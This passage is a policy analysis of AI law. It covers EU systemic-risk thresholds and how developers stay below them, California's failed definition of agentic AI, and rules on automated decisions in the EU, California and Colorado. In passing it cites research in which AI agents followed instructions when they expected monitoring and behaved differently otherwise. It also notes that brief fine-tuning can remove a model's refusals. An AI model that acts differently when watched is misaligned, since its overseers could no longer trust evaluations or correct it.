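The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the annex in *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The criteria include the number of parameters, the training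 data, the compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach among businesses and consumers.

The European Commission states that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating a model for stricter rules. A model's ability to act by itself, which none of the compute thresholds measures, can therefore bring it under those rules even if its training used little computing power.

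The criterion is awkward to apply because the model's developer may not control the tools. Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, and each has its own provider. If a travel company connects a model to a browser and a payment account, designating the model would put the systemic-risk duties on its developer. It would not make the company's agent a high-risk system, since that still depends on the agent's intended purpose.

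There is no public confirmation that the Commission has designated any model under Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but none appears to be public. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had "de-prioritized" further rules on the criteria for designation. The same plan included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission could still designate a model under the existing annex, but providers have little guidance on how much autonomy would be enough for designation.

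### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk class can show compliance with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, or by another method. The code's chapter on safety and security covers agents in much more detail than the Act does.

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers must assess at least four risks: loss of control over the model, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks. Their evaluations must show what the model can do in practice, including when it has tools and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model plan and carry out a series of steps. A developer therefore can't test only single questions and answers if customers will use the model for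 week-long tasks. Developers must also consider whether the model can keep learning after release and whether several AI systems might collude or fail to coordinate.

The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for later improvements and for the limits of its tests. If the risk is too high, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again. Independent evaluators take part in the assessment.

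These commitments suit agents better than the Act's high-risk rules in one respect, because they do not depend on what the vendor says the product is for. But they apply only to developers of models with systemic risk. If a firm built an agent on the 6.3 × 10^24 model from the example and connected it to thousands of company mailboxes, neither it nor the model's developer would have to run the code's tests unless the Commission designated the model. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The first disputes over which models count as having systemic risk may therefore come soon.

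### Four ways to stay below a threshold

Developers can gain capability without adding much to the official total, and they often have commercial reasons to do so.

**Training a small model on a large one's outputs.** Suppose one firm used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model with 400 billion parameters. A second firm pays to generate 5 trillion tokens of text with it, then trains a model with 8 billion parameters on that text. Generating the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the small model takes 0.24 × 10^24. Under the European Commission's guidelines, both amounts count toward the small model's total if the text is not publicly accessible, which makes 4.2 × 10^24. The 5 × 10^25 used to train the large model does not count, although much of the small model's ability comes from that training. If the text is publicly accessible, only the 0.24 × 10^24 counts.

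The answer is less clear if the first firm makes the small model itself. The Commission treats a provider's development work after its large training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and it lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A regulator could argue that the smaller version belongs in the same regulatory class as the larger model it came from. New York's legislators wrote a provision that dealt directly with distillation but later removed it.

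Distillation is common. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on the outputs of R1, its large reasoning model. Lower running costs are reason enough to distill a model, and there is no good public evidence that any firm has done so to stay below a legal threshold.

**Compute at the time of use.** A model can often solve harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning or makes many attempts. None of the thresholds counts this compute. The EU total covers activities meant to improve a model before deployment, and the American totals cover training and modification. In the 70-billion-parameter example, an agent that generates 10 million tokens for one task uses about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A million such tasks would use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than a fifth of the original training compute, but the official total would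 rise only if the developer used the results for more training.

Developers do this openly. OpenAI promoted the longer reasoning of o1, released in September 2024, and other developers followed. The evidence again suggests that their motive is better performance. This may be the largest gap in the compute count for agents, which work through many steps and can use a lot of compute on each. In the EU, regulators could consider the resulting abilities when deciding whether to designate a model under Annex XIII.

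The EU rules largely anticipate that firms might split development among themselves. A company that has another firm develop a model for it, then puts the model on the market under its own name, is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. Developers who merge several models, or start from existing ones, must add up the compute used to train them all. In California and New York, a group cannot avoid the revenue condition by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary, because the revenue of affiliates counts. An independent laboratory with little revenue is harder to cover, even if its investors are rich. No firms are known to have split a project to avoid these laws.

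**Modifying another firm's model.** Many companies fine-tune an existing model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The Stack's report *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". The Commission therefore treats a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

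For the 70-billion-parameter model, one-third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. A company that fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of customer emails uses one fifty-thousandth of that. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". Fine-tuning below the threshold is therefore routine, but the amount of compute used does not reliably indicate its effects. A short training run can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and connecting the model to new tools requires no training.

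The one-third rule also makes it unclear who is responsible for some modified models that pass the 10^25 threshold. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another firm uses 2.5 × 10^24 more to modify it. The total exceeds 10^25, but the second firm used less than one-third of the original compute, so it would normally not be the modified model's provider. The first firm's own model remains below the threshold. The Commission could still find that the modification caused a significant change, because one-third is only an indication, but it has not explained how to treat this case or a series of modifications by different firms.

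SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It adds later modifications to the original total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by dividing its own training into stages. It is less clear whether a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model has "trained" one.

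### Compute or capability?

These gaps are a reason to measure what a model can do and ignore how its developer made it. The 10^25 figure dates from 2024, and better algorithms let developers get more from the same compute. The Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary. The European Commission does not tie "high-impact capabilities" to a fixed level, because they depend on the most advanced models of the time. Since that standard rises every year, a fixed threshold can catch models that have become ordinary and miss efficient ones that are among the most advanced.

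But capability is hard to use as the criterion for which models the law covers. A developer would have to know its test results before it knew whether the law required it to test. It would also have a reason to test badly, since a model given no tools and little time will look less capable. Even an honest developer may get a misleading result, because Gardhouse and colleagues cite research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring and behaved differently otherwise. In 2025 the Commission expected external evaluators' methods to be inconsistent at first. Developers can also plan around the 10^25 threshold more easily than around "equivalent" capabilities. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk makes uncertainty a permanent part of the law because it creates a flexible category with unclear limits.

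It is better to use compute to decide who must test, and capability to decide which other models belong in the class and which can leave it. Articles 51 and 52 already work this way. Models above the compute threshold are presumed to belong, their developers can present evidence that they are less capable, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. If a model is wrongly included, its developer has to do some tests and paperwork. Missing a capable model is more serious, because a developer below the threshold has no duty to produce the results that would show the model belongs in the class. The Commission would have to find such models through the scientific panel, its own evaluations or incident reports.

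The delay over designation is more damaging than any error in the threshold. If the Commission raises the 10^25 threshold after its review, as the growth of training runs might justify, more of the models behind everyday agents will fall below it, and the Commission will be able to bring the exceptional ones back only by designating them under Annex XIII. The American laws give regulators no comparable power. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and can recommend changes, but a small, highly capable model stays outside SB 53 until the legislature amends the law.

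## California's failed bill to define agentic AI

The EU's AI Act covers agents without defining them, and the compute thresholds don't depend on whether a model acts at all. In 2026 Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, put a definition of "agentic artificial intelligence" into a bill, SB 1106. The wording changed almost completely within three weeks, and the bill died in committee in August. It would have placed no duties on firms, but both versions of the definition make good test cases because a firm could have stayed outside them by changing very little.

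### From data brokers to agents

SB 1106 began on 13 February 2026 as a bill about data brokers, firms that collect and sell people's personal information. Brokers in California must check a state system for deletion requests at least every 45 days, and the bill would have shortened that to 30 days. FastDemocracy's *Data brokers* (2026), which records the bill under its original title, lists the Senate's 39–0 vote on 19 May.

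Cabaldon replaced the bill's text on 11 June, after it had moved from the Senate to the Assembly. The Senate had voted 39–0 for the bill 23 days before the definition was added, and it never voted on the definition itself. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, gives the 39–0 vote directly above the subject "Agentic artificial intelligence", so a reader could easily conclude that the Senate had approved the definition unanimously.

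At the July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted 12–0 to approve the bill with amendments that replaced the June definition. The bill then went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which examines what bills would cost the state. That committee put it on the suspense file, a list of bills it sets aside to decide together at one hearing.

The California Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026) lists the bill's result on 13 August as "Hold in committee", without a reason. No organisation had registered opposition. Cost is a plausible explanation, since the bill gave two state bodies more to study, but this is a guess. At the same hearing the committee passed SB 947, on automated decisions about employees, so it had no general objection to AI bills. California's legislative session has since ended, according to WilmerHale's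 *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

SB 1106 would have had modest effects at first if it had passed. The Office of Emergency Services, which already studies how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, would have had to cover agentic AI in its recommendations. The state's inventory of high-risk software would also have listed agents. The bill would also have added the definition to a law on disclosing training data, though none of that law's requirements used it.

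But lawmakers tend to reuse legal definitions. Only 18 months after California's definition of AI took effect, the committee's staff counted 13 sections of state law that used it. Later bills that imposed duties would probably have borrowed the definition of agentic AI in the same way.

### The June and July definitions

The June version applied only to "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output depends partly on chance. Most language models are stochastic in ordinary use because they pick each piece of text at random from a weighted list of likely ones. The AI also had to be capable of planning, acting and "egressing" a network or shell. Egressing means getting out, for instance by sending data from a company's network to the internet, and a shell is a program that passes typed commands to a computer's operating system.

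| Element | June version | July version |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of software | "Stochastic" AI, alone or together with other agentic AI | Any AI system |
| Planning | Pursues multistep or abstract objectives by splitting up or delegating tasks | The same, but "independently" |
| Adjusting to results without consent | Optional ("may include") | Apparently required |
| Acting | Required: for example running code, using tools, buying things or entering accounts | Required, with much the same examples |
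| Leaving a network or shell | Required | No longer required |
| Exclusion | Systems that "can respond only" to direct prompts and have no network egress or shell access | Systems that "only" respond to direct prompts and lack such access |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy organisation, supported the bill on condition that the June definition changed. It objected to "stochastic" because the word describes how current language models work and leaves out agents built in other ways, some of them already on sale. A regulator would also have had to establish how random a system was before enforcing the law.

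CAIDP also opposed requiring a system to have all three capabilities. A system that carried out tasks and used outside services would have been covered only if it could also leave its network independently. CAIDP expected the references to network egress, purchases and password-protected accounts to become outdated as firms put agents to new uses.

The July version, which Cabaldon supplied himself, met most of these objections. It dropped "stochastic" and reduced the purchases and accounts to examples of how a system might "act in the world". But it created a new problem by cutting the words "may include", which in June had made changing behaviour in response to outcomes an optional part of an agent's planning. Without them, adjusting "rather than waiting for user instruction or consent" reads like a requirement.

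The definition also contained a plain mistake, because its list of examples ends with "operating outside its own" and no noun follows. Cabaldon presumably meant the system's own network or environment, but a court would have had to guess. The committee approved the wording with the noun missing, and the amended bill repeated the mistake in both of the laws to which it added the definition.

### Simple and broad

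The committee's staff called the June definition "neither simple nor broad" and thought a general term should be both. In their view, firms, agencies and courts should be able to tell whether a law covers a product without answering highly technical questions about its design. They also thought a definition tied to current technology would miss products that cause the same problems by other means. They concluded that a definition will last longer if it describes a system's behaviour and does not specify the underlying technology.

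They proposed alternative wording, based on features the OECD found in academic definitions. It covers any AI system with at least one agent that can break down tasks "autonomously or semi-autonomously", adjust when circumstances change, and "select, direct, or execute actions" in pursuit of complex objectives. The committee printed this alternative but adopted Cabaldon's wording.

CAIDP's proposed definition joined its conditions with "or", so planning and carrying out tasks with little or no human intervention would have been enough. But it covered only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". This matches the OECD's usual sense of agentic AI, but it would leave out a single agent that buys a plane ticket or deletes a database. Although CAIDP had complained about gaps, a vendor could avoid its definition by running one agent instead of several.

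The staff's wording, by contrast, could cover too much. A navigation app splits a journey into stages, adapts to traffic and selects the next turn. Whether it is agentic AI would depend on whether driving across town is a "complex" objective, and the wording provides no way to decide that. The staff expected later laws to narrow the term, for example by defining a "covered AI system", and argued that legislators find it easier to narrow a broad definition than to widen a narrow one. That is probably right, but the general definition would then do little to distinguish AI that helps from AI that acts, and legislators would have to draw that line in each later law.

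### Three products on the edge

Three hypothetical products test the bill's wording: a coding agent that asks the user to click before it runs each command, a chatbot that acts through another company's plug-in, and a planning program that uses no randomness.

| Product | June version | July version | Staff's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with clicks | Covered if it can leave its network or shell | May escape through "waiting for user instruction or consent" | Covered by "semi-autonomously" |
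| Chatbot with outside plug-in | May escape through "other agentic artificial intelligence" | May escape through "system" | Probably covered by "select, direct" |
| Non-random planner | Escapes through "stochastic" | Probably covered | Probably covered |

The coding agent plans a repair to a company's website, writes the commands and runs each one only after a programmer clicks to approve it. That approval didn't matter under the bill's June version, because its definition treated acting without consent as optional. Under the July version, the vendor could argue that its agent falls outside the definition because it always waits for approval.

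A regulator could reply that the agent revises its plan after a failed test without asking anybody, and needs a click only to run the next command. The regulator could also point to the word "can". If a customer can turn off the approval clicks in the settings, the product can work without consent, however this customer uses it. The vendor might then sell a separate edition without that setting. If programmers approved every command within a second, that edition would do the same work as the original with almost no more supervision.

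Suppose a chatbot plans a weekend away, and another company's plug-in books the hotel and the train. On a natural reading of both versions of the bill, the chatbot is "using external tools". The chatbot's developer would argue that it only writes text, which the other company chose to turn into bookings. The June version gave this argument some support because it counted a system's abilities together with those of "other agentic artificial intelligence", which a plug-in that follows fixed rules is not. The July version removed that phrase but didn't specify whether the "system" includes the plug-in.

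The two firms could strengthen their case for the exclusion by reversing the connection. If the plug-in's server sends prompts to the chatbot and collects the replies, the chatbot only responds to prompts and needs no outgoing access, which is close to what the exclusion describes. The traveller would notice no difference. The European Commission's draft guidelines counter this tactic by treating a split product as a whole when its parts together serve a high-risk purpose, but SB 1106 had no similar rule.

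A warehouse planning program can order stock, check deliveries and make a new plan when a lorry is late, yet always produce the same plan from the same data. The June version of the bill would have excluded such a program, no matter how much it bought. Vendors of language-model agents could have argued that their products were excluded too, since many models have a setting that makes them always choose the most likely next piece of text. In practice, small differences in computation can still change the output, so a case about such an agent might have depended on how much randomness the definition required.

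The warehouse program's vendor lost that defence in July, but could still argue that software following fixed rules does not "infer" anything and so is not AI under California's general definition. This argument is weaker than in the EU, because California's definition has no counterpart to the EU recital that excludes such software.

The exclusion is hard to apply to a fourth product, the supermarket's hiring assistant when it is set up to act on its own. Suppose the chain runs the assistant on its own servers, and a manager types a single instruction to fill ten jobs. The assistant marks applicants as rejected in the chain's database, and an older program sends the letters. The assistant has no shell and never leaves the network, and the vendor could argue that it only responded to a direct instruction. Neither version of the bill limits how many actions a system may take from one prompt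 and still count as only responding. Keeping the software inside the company's network gives no extra protection to the applicants who receive the letters.

### SB 1159 and the meaning of "person"

On 13 August, the day SB 1106 stalled, the Assembly passed another of Cabaldon's bills, SB 1159, by 74 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The bill concerns laws that let a "person" request public records, speak at meetings or comment on proposed rules. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), "person" in these laws does not include "artificial intelligence systems, autonomous agents, or robots, whether physical or digital".

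The law defines artificial intelligence but not "autonomous agent". It treats agents, chatbots and robots the same, so a separate definition is hardly necessary and firms gain nothing by reclassifying their products from one group to another.

SB 1159 distinguishes between software that participates on its own behalf and a person who uses software. People may still use AI, including autonomous agents, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the amount of use is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". A resident could have an agent draft and file an objection to a building project, but could not have it file ten thousand. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the rule as requiring comments from "real people, not AI bots", which makes it sound stricter than it is.

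The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026) traces the bill to incidents such as one in 2025, when Southern California's air pollution authority was considering a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through an AI-powered platform, and the authority's board dropped the plan. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three had not written the comments sent in their names.

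Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected that the bill would hinder public participation without doing much about fraud. The air pollution case partly supports their objection, because those comments arrived under human names and excluding software from the definition of "person" would not have exposed them. A clause that the committee proposed in June is more useful here because it prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency, whether an agent sent the messages by itself or a consultant sent them.

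### Agents in other states' bills

In supporting SB 1106, CAIDP wrote that the bill would be the first state or federal law in the US to define agentic AI. No state appears to have enacted a definition since. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 bills in 42 states during 2025 for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum and found few that dealt with agents directly. They expected the subject to get more attention in 2026, and several states have since named agents in bills or laws.

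Most of these texts don't need a definition, for the same reason SB 1159 doesn't. Delaware's House Bill 191, signed on 23 April 2026, bars any "nonhuman entity, including an agent powered by AI" from holding a nursing or medical licence, according to BillSponsor's *Delaware House Bill 191* (2026). Since every nonhuman entity is ineligible, nobody has to decide which ones are agents. California's AB 316 goes further in ignoring the difference between tools and agents. As Gluck and colleagues explain, a developer sued for harm cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, even if the product was marketed as fully independent.

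Legislators have had less trouble defining the wider term, "artificial intelligence". Mississippi's *House Bill 1723* (2026), whose stated purpose is to define that term, reached the governor with a definition close to the OECD's older one. The bill's definition refers to systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". An agent usually starts from a human objective and sets its own intermediate goals, so it would probably count as AI under the bill, but the definition wouldn't distinguish it from other AI.

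Delaware has come closest to a law that treats AI agents differently from other AI. In July 2025 its governor signed HJR 7, a resolution directing the state's AI commission to design a "regulatory sandbox" for agentic AI, meaning a supervised trial in which firms are exempt from some ordinary rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was drafting a framework to test agentic AI in corporate governance. A draft bill followed on 2 June 2026, proposing a new kind of company, the "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), whose business would be run by AI agents.

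The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) defines "AI agent" and lets firms apply to its sandbox only to test an "innovation", which it defines as using an AI agent to conduct business in a new and beneficial way. The sandbox committee can exempt admitted firms from state regulations and licensing requirements, but criminal law, consumer protection law and liability for damages would still apply.

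This reverses the usual incentive. Under the EU's high-risk rules, a vendor benefits if its product looks like a modest tool, but in Delaware a firm with an ordinary invoicing program would have a reason to call it an agent. A draft federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, could create a similar incentive. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that it would give consumers' authorised shopping agents access to large platforms "on the same terms as a user".

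Delaware's draft combines the label with a review of each applicant. Applicants would have to describe their test and its risks to outsiders, prove that they had enough capital, and swear that they could shut the agent down. The committee would approve firms one at a time, and any agency could refuse an exemption from its own rules. This process can work for a trial with a limited number of companies, but not for a law that has to classify every agent on the market.

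The proposal had not become law when Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and Norm Ai's chief executive, John Nay, presented it to the public that July. The Next Web pointed out in *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* that the secretary of state would run the programme and Nay's firm is building the technology. Under the draft, the secretary of state would also chair the committee that decides which firms can join.

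## When a person signs off: rules on automated decisions in the EU, California and Colorado

Under the July version of California's SB 1106, a vendor might have escaped the definition of an agent by adding an approval click. Such a click also matters under laws on automated decisions, which apply whether or not the software counts as an agent. These laws protect people who stand to lose a loan, a job or a home, and some apply only if software made the decision. Firms therefore have a reason to have a person sign off at the end, and lawmakers have to settle whether that person's approval counts as making the decision.

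The EU, California and Colorado differ on whether their rules on automated decisions still apply when a person signs off. The EU's Court of Justice treats a credit score as a decision in its own right if lenders rely on it heavily enough. California's privacy agency exempts a decision from its rules if the person who signs it meets three conditions. Colorado's law applies if software materially influenced the outcome, regardless of who signs.

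### A refused loan in Germany

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it would not disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets.

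OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse and, when that failed, went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Her claim depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Firms may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Anyone facing an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which was close to what OQ wanted.

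SCHUFA said that it only sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions about contracts. If that were right, Article 22 could apply only to the lender, and a lender whose employee signed the refusal might argue that the article applied to no one.

The Court of Justice rejected this view in *OQ v Land Hessen* on 7 December 2023. The judgment sets out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The third condition was met because the Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly"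 on it.

This moves the automated decision earlier in the process, to when SCHUFA calculates the score, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The CJEU saw a risk that firms would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them, leaving a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She might have a right to one from the lender, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

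The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. Germany's provision on credit scores regulates how firms use them, not how agencies produce them. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the provision was compatible with Article 22. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden so the court could decide whether German law provides an exemption.

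### How strongly is "strongly"?

The Court of Justice set no percentage. As Verfassungsblog (2023) observed, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave, so whether a score counts as a decision depends on what the agency's customers usually do with it.

For example, a credit agency might sell the same score to two banks, each of which receives 1,000 applications from people below the usual cut-off. The first bank refuses 980 of them. The second asks for payslips and lends to 400. The agency calculates the score the same way for both banks, but it has probably made automated decisions about the first bank's applicants and not about the second's. It may not know how each bank uses the score, and it clearly benefits if its customers say they consider other things too. After the judgment, SCHUFA reported that most of its customers considered the score important but not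 usually decisive by itself.

A court could check such a statement against the bank's records of whom it refused, which is easier than establishing how carefully an employee read a file. The figures can still mislead, because a careful employee might also have refused most of the first bank's 980 applicants. Someone with three unpaid debts, for example, is a poor risk however carefully the file is read. Applicants whose score and file conflict, such as someone with a low score but a secure job and large savings, would be more informative, because their cases would show whether the bank follows the score or the file.

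The judgment concerned a chain of separate firms. If one firm both calculates the score and makes the decision, the case depends more directly on what its employee does. Guidelines adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 require human oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The supermarket manager who approves 300 proposals in ten minutes has the authority, but her clicks are surely a token gesture. If the vendor runs the scoring as its own service, as SCHUFA does, the reasoning in OQ's case could make the vendor responsible for an automated decision as well.

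The Court returned to the right to an explanation in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An agency that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. SCHUFA could therefore no longer refuse to explain a score to an applicant like OQ simply by calling its weights a secret.

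### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a wider package on data law. The package is also called the Digital Omnibus, but it is separate from the one that amended the AI Act. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Article 22 would list when firms may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Addleshaw Goddard says firms could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

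The second change matters more to lenders. Customers can now object that automation isn't "necessary" for a loan if an employee could have read the application. The change would remove that objection. Lenders would also have less reason to employ nominal reviewers, because they could automate decisions openly. Customers would lose some protection before the decision but could still demand human intervention afterwards.

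Critics focus on the first change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the provision would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) also want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked for clarification so that the changes would be "meaningful and legally sound". A prohibition matters in practice because, as the Court of Justice held in OQ's case, a firm can infringe it even if the person affected never invokes it. This helps people who don't know that software rejected them.

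The change may not survive. A draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to remove it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported that week, in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of it therefore remain in force.

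### California: from helping to replacing

The California Privacy Protection Agency's first definition would have covered much of what SCHUFA's customers do. Its draft rules of November 2024 applied to *automated decision-making technology* (ADMT) that replaced human decisions or "substantially facilitated" them. Software substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a key factor in it. The rules would have covered a score that a manager used as her main reason for rejecting someone, even if she had thought about the decision.

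In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to software that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency wanted to focus on a higher-risk use, "a use without any human involvement", and to make the rules simpler for businesses. Commenters had asked for a definition closer to those in other jurisdictions. The agency's board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and businesses must comply with the ADMT part by 1 January 2027.

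The rules apply to significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. A business that uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) for one of these must tell people beforehand, explain the technology's logic and the outcome on request, and let people opt out. The opt-out has exceptions, including one for businesses that offer an appeal to a human and another for certain hiring decisions.

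Software "substantially replaces" a human decision if the business uses its output to decide without human involvement. Having an employee somewhere in the process is not enough for human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The agency estimated that the May redraft cut businesses' first-year costs by 64% for the whole package, which also covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and by 83% for the rules on ADMT. The second figure suggests how much regulation a change of scope can remove, but the shift from "facilitate" to "replace" accounts for only part of it, because the redraft also dropped rules on profiling for behavioural advertising and on using personal data to train ADMT, and removed insurance, criminal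 justice and essential goods from the definition of a significant decision.

Critics feared that businesses would appoint nominal reviewers to stay outside the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency responded mainly with the three conditions. A reviewer who approves whatever the software proposes, without looking at anything else, fails the second condition, so her employer is still using ADMT. Similarly, the agency excludes ordinary software such as spreadsheets only if it does not replace human decision-making. The agency said this was to stop businesses from escaping the rules by configuring such software to make significant decisions alone. It also reserved the right to revisit the definition.

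This reply works when the review is an obvious sham. The supermarket manager who spends two seconds on each applicant has not reviewed "other relevant information", whatever her job description says. But suppose she spends a minute on each, looking at the score first and then skimming the application, and agrees with the software 297 times out of 300. She understands the score, has seen other information and can change the result. The chain could reasonably argue that it uses no ADMT at all, although the score has probably determined nearly every outcome.

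Reviewing 300 applicants takes five hours at one minute each and 25 hours at five minutes each. The rule sets no minimum, so a chain that wants to save its managers' time has a reason to find out how little review is enough. The chain also makes the first assessment of whether its manager's involvement is sufficient. If it concludes that it is, it doesn't have to send applicants the notice about ADMT, and a rejected applicant may never learn that there was a score to ask about.

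### Colorado: influence counts, whoever signs

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were "a substantial factor" in making one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers had to carry out impact assessments. After long disputes over these duties, the legislature replaced the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official record of the new bill, shows that a senator introduced it on 1 May 2026 and that the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

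The new act has much lighter duties. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give customers documentation on a system's intended uses, training data and limits. Deployers must tell people that they use such a system and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, describe the system's role in it. The person affected can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The act drops the impact assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination, though existing anti-discrimination law still applies. It covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for businesses to comply with California's rules.

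The act's scope is wide despite the light duties. It applies to ADMT that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The definition has two parts, and both must be true:

- The output is a "non-de minimis" factor in the decision, meaning that it is more than negligible.
- The output affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring, recommending or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

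Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count. The definition doesn't exempt decisions that a person reviews, so the law would normally cover the supermarket's scoring set-up even if the manager read every application in full.

The second part can still be disputed. Suppose the software gives an applicant 35 points out of 100 and the manager, having read his application, rejects him. The chain could argue that she would have rejected him anyway, so the score did not affect the outcome. Nobody can rerun the decision without the score to check. The applicant would reply that scoring is on the act's list of ways to affect an outcome, and that a manager who has seen a 35 reads the rest of the application differently. The Colorado General Assembly anticipated such arguments and allowed the attorney general to issue rules on "materially influence", with presumptions, examples and objective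 indicators. A presumption that a score displayed before the decision influenced it would resolve most of these cases.

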